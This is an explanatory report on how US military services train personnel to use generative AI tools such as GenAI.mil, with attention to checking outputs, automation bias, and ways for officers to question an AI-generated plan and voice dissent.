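About a week later, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had released no formal training or comprehensive guides, only a ban on uploading personal data (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), had promised free sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI". Perhaps the sessions existed and few people had heard of them. More confidence might help the senior enlisted Air Force leader who refused to use the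 platform until somebody explained which tasks it was for, but it would be bad for anyone who already believes whatever a chatbot writes.

Even a very short lesson could have covered one of the platform's settings. According to a defence official, the first chatbot on offer, Google's Gemini, drew on stored web pages unless the user switched this off. The department advertised web searches as a way to make answers reliable, while the official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy" and thought the average user would not know to look for the setting. Web searches help with questions about last week's news, but an officer who wants a safety limit from a specific Army manual could get a figure from a hobbyist's website instead.

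By June 2026 the platform had 1.5 million users, and 50,000 people, or one user in 30, had signed up for training, with others on a waiting list (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Some of the rest may have learned from their own service or from the free on-demand lessons mentioned in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Use has since grown to more than two million people in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

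Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, compared the risks with those of a web browser, which people can also use in ways the department forbids. The comparison is fair for misuse, but a browser does not draft a report to Congress, one of the uses Michael praised. A well-meaning employee can pass on a chatbot's mistake without breaking any rule.

The Marine Corps has been clearer about who is responsible. Its January 2026 order, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, requires users to verify any GenAI.mil output they use for official purposes and holds them accountable for the result. For training, it directs them to self-help material. In May the Corps ordered all Marines, including reservists, to complete a 45-minute online course by the end of the year. That order, *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course*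 (2026), aims to give Marines "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" so that they work faster. Its course description does not mention checking outputs, though a spokesman told Marine Corps Times that the course covers responsible use (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end*, 2026).

In its online guide *Practical SI Use for Marines*, Semper Admin tells Marines to verify every fact, citation and number. That works for a one-page memo, but for a long summary it could take more time than reading the original, and people tend to ignore a rule they cannot follow in full. Marines also need to learn what to check first, such as a number somebody is about to act on.

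In *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (National Guard Magazine, 2026), a captain in the Pennsylvania National Guard says GenAI.mil can summarise 20 personnel files in about five minutes. The job used to take three hours, or nine minutes per file. The captain insists on double-checking. Checking all 20 files by the old method would use up the whole saving, while checking five would take 45 minutes and still save more than two hours. Somebody senior has to decide how much checking is enough.

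### Courses for officers and specialists

Some courses last much longer than 45 minutes. The National Guard leaves training largely to the states, and Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme of the Army War College teaches a beginners' course on AI and prompting, followed by an advanced course on the thinking skills users need. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes a two-day version of the advanced course. The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, which educates mid-career officers, has tried a wargame and an elective. Hauck, who works for the college, describes them in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026) and *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026).

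| Course | Who takes it | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps basic course | All Marines | 45 minutes | AI concepts, uses and responsible use |
| Pennsylvania Guard advanced course | Soldiers and civilian staff | Two days | Thinking through problems, and where AI can responsibly help |
| Staff college wargame | 32 students in the exercise | Two hours of teaching, then one day | Writing prompts, overriding outputs and reviewing the AI's results |
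| Staff college elective | 130 students | 48 hours | How language models work, and building AI agents |
| West Point's AI105 | All first-year cadets | One course | Computing, cyberspace and AI, with critical thinking |

West Point made AI105 compulsory starting with the Class of 2029, according to its *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. That class arrived in the summer of 2025. The cadets who did well in the aircraft experiment took part in May 2025, so AI105 cannot explain their result. Cadets also take a core course on technology in warfare and can choose a five-course minor in AI.

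Instructors open the staff college's elective by asking students how their rifles work. Soldiers learn to take a rifle apart and deal with malfunctions, and the instructors want them to understand AI in the same way. But AI errors can be harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because a wrong answer from a language model can look exactly like a right one. Students who know how the model processes text can understand why it makes things up, but that knowledge doesn't let them identify which sentence it made up. The students finish by building software agents for their next units. They could also swap agents and spend an afternoon trying to make them fail.

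The Pentagon is making AI a compulsory part of training for its cybersecurity staff, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. Mark Gorak, a senior official responsible for that workforce, also wants to hire people based on how they perform realistic tasks on a simulated network, with AI to help and a strict time limit, rather than on their credentials. An examiner could test target analysts similarly, by giving them two hours to check 50 files containing a few planted errors.

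It is unclear whether Maven's users must pass the kind of exam CSET recommends. *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is reshaping its training to make AI part of its core job expectations. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that a defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" requirements in December 2026, a year after GenAI.mil opened.

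Other countries are also working on teaching their forces to use AI. Japan's defence ministry issued its first AI policy in July 2024, calling for human involvement because AI can be wrong or biased, and its air force has stressed the need to teach AI literacy. Britain's defence laboratory commissioned short stories from the writers P. W. Singer and August Cole. In one of them, "The AI of Beresford Bridge", commanders who are too eager to experiment with AI break the rules of war. A story can show how ambition and hurry lead to bad decisions more easily than a lecture on neural networks can, but it doesn't give readers practice in spotting AI errors, such as a mislabelled lorry. A Zambian lieutenant colonel took the American staff college's elective and built an assistant for looking up doctrine.

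### The Political Declaration and the workforce audit

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. Under its training clause, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training should let them make judgements suited to the situation and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

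The clause also covers people who approve the use of AI, which is valuable because they may include generals who never use the software themselves. But the declaration is not legally binding, and because the clause sets no minimum training hours and requires no test, a government could claim to comply by showing everyone a video.

The Pentagon would also have trouble showing who needs training. In December 2023 GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that required AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs but had not made anyone responsible for labelling the posts in its personnel databases or developing a qualification programme. It later planned to finish the labelling by September 2026 and the remaining work by March 2027, but said it needed more money. It is unclear whether the department met the 2026 date.

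GAO's examples of AI workers include computer scientists, but an artillery officer who approves targets in Maven might not count as an AI worker. Even a complete list of AI workers could therefore omit many of the people who most need to practise catching errors. The department could probably find these people faster by checking who has a Maven account. Someone would then have to organise the teaching, and Oliverio reported that the Responsible AI office was short of staff.

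### What different people need to know

The *DoD AI Education Strategy* of 2020 sorts learners into six groups by whether they lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. A radar operator and a clerk who drafts award citations would both fall into the last group, although a mistake by the operator can kill people within a minute, while the clerk can correct one the following week. Basing training on the decisions people make would make more sense.

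Operators need to know the conditions in which their system fails and what else to check when it might be failing. A Patriot operator in 2003, for example, needed to know about the false missile warnings and the display that could reveal some of them. Software updates can make this knowledge out of date, so each substantial one should come with a new lesson.

Staff officers who turn the software's output into a briefing need to be able to trace each important claim to a document, an image or a person, and they should find out how old that source is. They should check any citation a chatbot gives, because the document may not exist or may not support the claim. Two reports that agree may both be based on a third. An officer who cannot find a source for a claim should label it in the briefing as unverified software output.

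A commander will rarely have time to trace an AI system's claims to their sources, but can ask which version the testers tried, in what conditions, and how many of the system's errors trained staff caught. The commander also controls how much time staff have to check its output. An hour with the testers might therefore be more useful to a commander than several days of lessons on how language models work.

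### Questioning a plan

Suppose a brigade has to get 120 vehicles across a river before dawn, at 5.30 a.m. At 2 p.m. the day before, its planning software proposes using a road bridge, starting at 5 a.m. and finishing in 20 minutes. The commander could ask these questions, in this order:

1. *When do I have to decide?* The units need their orders by 6 p.m., so the staff have four hours. Settling this at the start keeps people from accepting the plan out of a vague feeling that they must hurry.
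2. *What has to be true for this to work?* The bridge has to carry tanks weighing nearly 70 tonnes, the column has to cross in 20 minutes, and the nearest enemy battalion has to stay where it is.
3. *How do we know?* The enemy's position comes from a patrol's report that morning, and the bridge's strength from a survey in 2019. Nobody can find a source for the 20 minutes.
4. *Can we check that without the software?* A captain works it out on paper. At 15 kilometres an hour the column moves 250 metres a minute. If the vehicles keep 100 metres apart, 2.5 of them cross each minute, and all 120 need 48 minutes. The last would cross in daylight, at 5.48.
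5. *What did the testers try it on?* They tried it on road marches but never on river crossings. The staff therefore look for problems peculiar to crossings, and notice that the plan has no recovery vehicle in case a lorry breaks down on the bridge.
6. *What did it leave out?* There is a ford four kilometres to the south that the tanks could use.
7. *What would change our minds, and who will find out by when?* Engineers will inspect the bridge by 5 p.m. If it cannot carry tanks, the tanks will go by the ford.

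The engineers report that the bridge is safe for lorries but not for tanks. The brigade sends the tanks to the ford, adds a recovery vehicle and starts the lorries at 4.30 a.m. It keeps the rest of the software's plan, which may still have saved its staff hours of work.

The commander can ask all of these questions without knowing how the software works or distrusting it in general. A commander with ten minutes instead of four hours could still ask what has to be true and how the staff know it.

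### Why people keep their doubts to themselves

The captain in this example was asked to do the sum, but in many headquarters a captain who noticed the problem unprompted would have to interrupt a colonel who already liked the plan. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that commanders who follow their own judgement and are wrong may look reckless, while those who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Junior officers have similar reasons to stay silent, because they could be blamed personally for a mistaken objection.

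Software can also make people in a group talk to each other less. Hay cites NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked less with each other before deciding. People who are tired or rushed find a quick, confident answer even more attractive.

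A rough calculation shows why this could matter more than a course. Suppose five officers read a plan with a serious error, each has a 30% chance of noticing it, and anyone who notices speaks up a quarter of the time. If they act independently, the chance that somebody objects is

1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.25)⁵ ≈ 32%.

A course that raised the chance of noticing to 40% would bring this to 41%. Getting officers to speak up three-quarters of the time instead would bring it to 72%. These figures are invented, and they favour the second remedy because speaking up had more room to improve. In a unit where everybody speaks freely but nobody can read satellite images, the course would help more. Officers who all look at the same screen will also tend to miss the same errors, so the real chances would be lower.

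One way to get more objections is to appoint a challenger, an officer whose job for the day is to argue against the plan. This protects the officer from accusations of disloyalty, since the objections were ordered. But colleagues may stop listening to someone who has to object to everything. Rotating the job would help, as would requiring the challenger to name the weakest claim in the plan, with evidence, instead of listing every possible worry.

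A red team is a separate group that plays the enemy or looks for ways to make the plan fail. It needs its own information to be of much use. In the staff college's wargame, the AI generated the enemy's reactions, which the students reviewed. That made the game faster, but if the same model helps write a brigade's plan and then predicts the enemy's response, it may overlook the same ford both times.

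Protected dissent means that people can object without damaging their careers. A commander can ask the most junior officer to speak first, before anyone knows what the senior officers think. A unit can record written objections, send a copy to a lawyer or inspector outside the chain of command, and require an answer before the decision. This might have brought the Minab analyst's note to the people choosing targets, but it would not have helped if commanders could bypass objections as they reportedly bypassed the alerts.

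Hay wants the Army to study these problems at its combat training centres, where researchers could vary stress, lack of sleep and how the software displays its advice. They could also plant an error in a plan and record who noticed it and who spoke up. If many officers noticed the error but few spoke up, the Army would know that another course on AI was the wrong remedy.

### The cost of too much doubt

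Sometimes a person should let a machine work without intervening. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safer, and can add to the load on someone already under stress.

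The example is a good argument against requiring a human to intervene in everything, but it is less useful for deciding how far to trust a planning tool. Catapult launches are much alike, and a bad one is obvious within seconds, so engineers can learn exactly when the computer is reliable. A brigade may cross a particular river only once, which leaves less opportunity to learn when a tool's plan for the crossing is reliable. Even for catapult launches, the Navy still tells pilots to monitor closely.

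Questioning AI recommendations also takes time. A challenger who delays a supply convoy by two hours over a trivial point may leave a unit without ammunition, and a staff that rejects every AI plan will fall back on its own plans, which may be worse. But there is often enough time for questions. The staff college's students played nine turns of their wargame in a day, at about 20 minutes each, compared with about two turns a day using dice. If they had spent another 20 minutes criticising the AI's results after every turn, the nine turns would have taken six hours instead of three and still fitted into the day.

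Commanders can also reserve the heavier checks for decisions they cannot reverse, and set a deadline for debate. A unit that records its objections can later see which ones were right. If only one in 50 objections to routine supply plans changed anything, the unit could move the officer who serves as challenger from those meetings to the ones about strikes.
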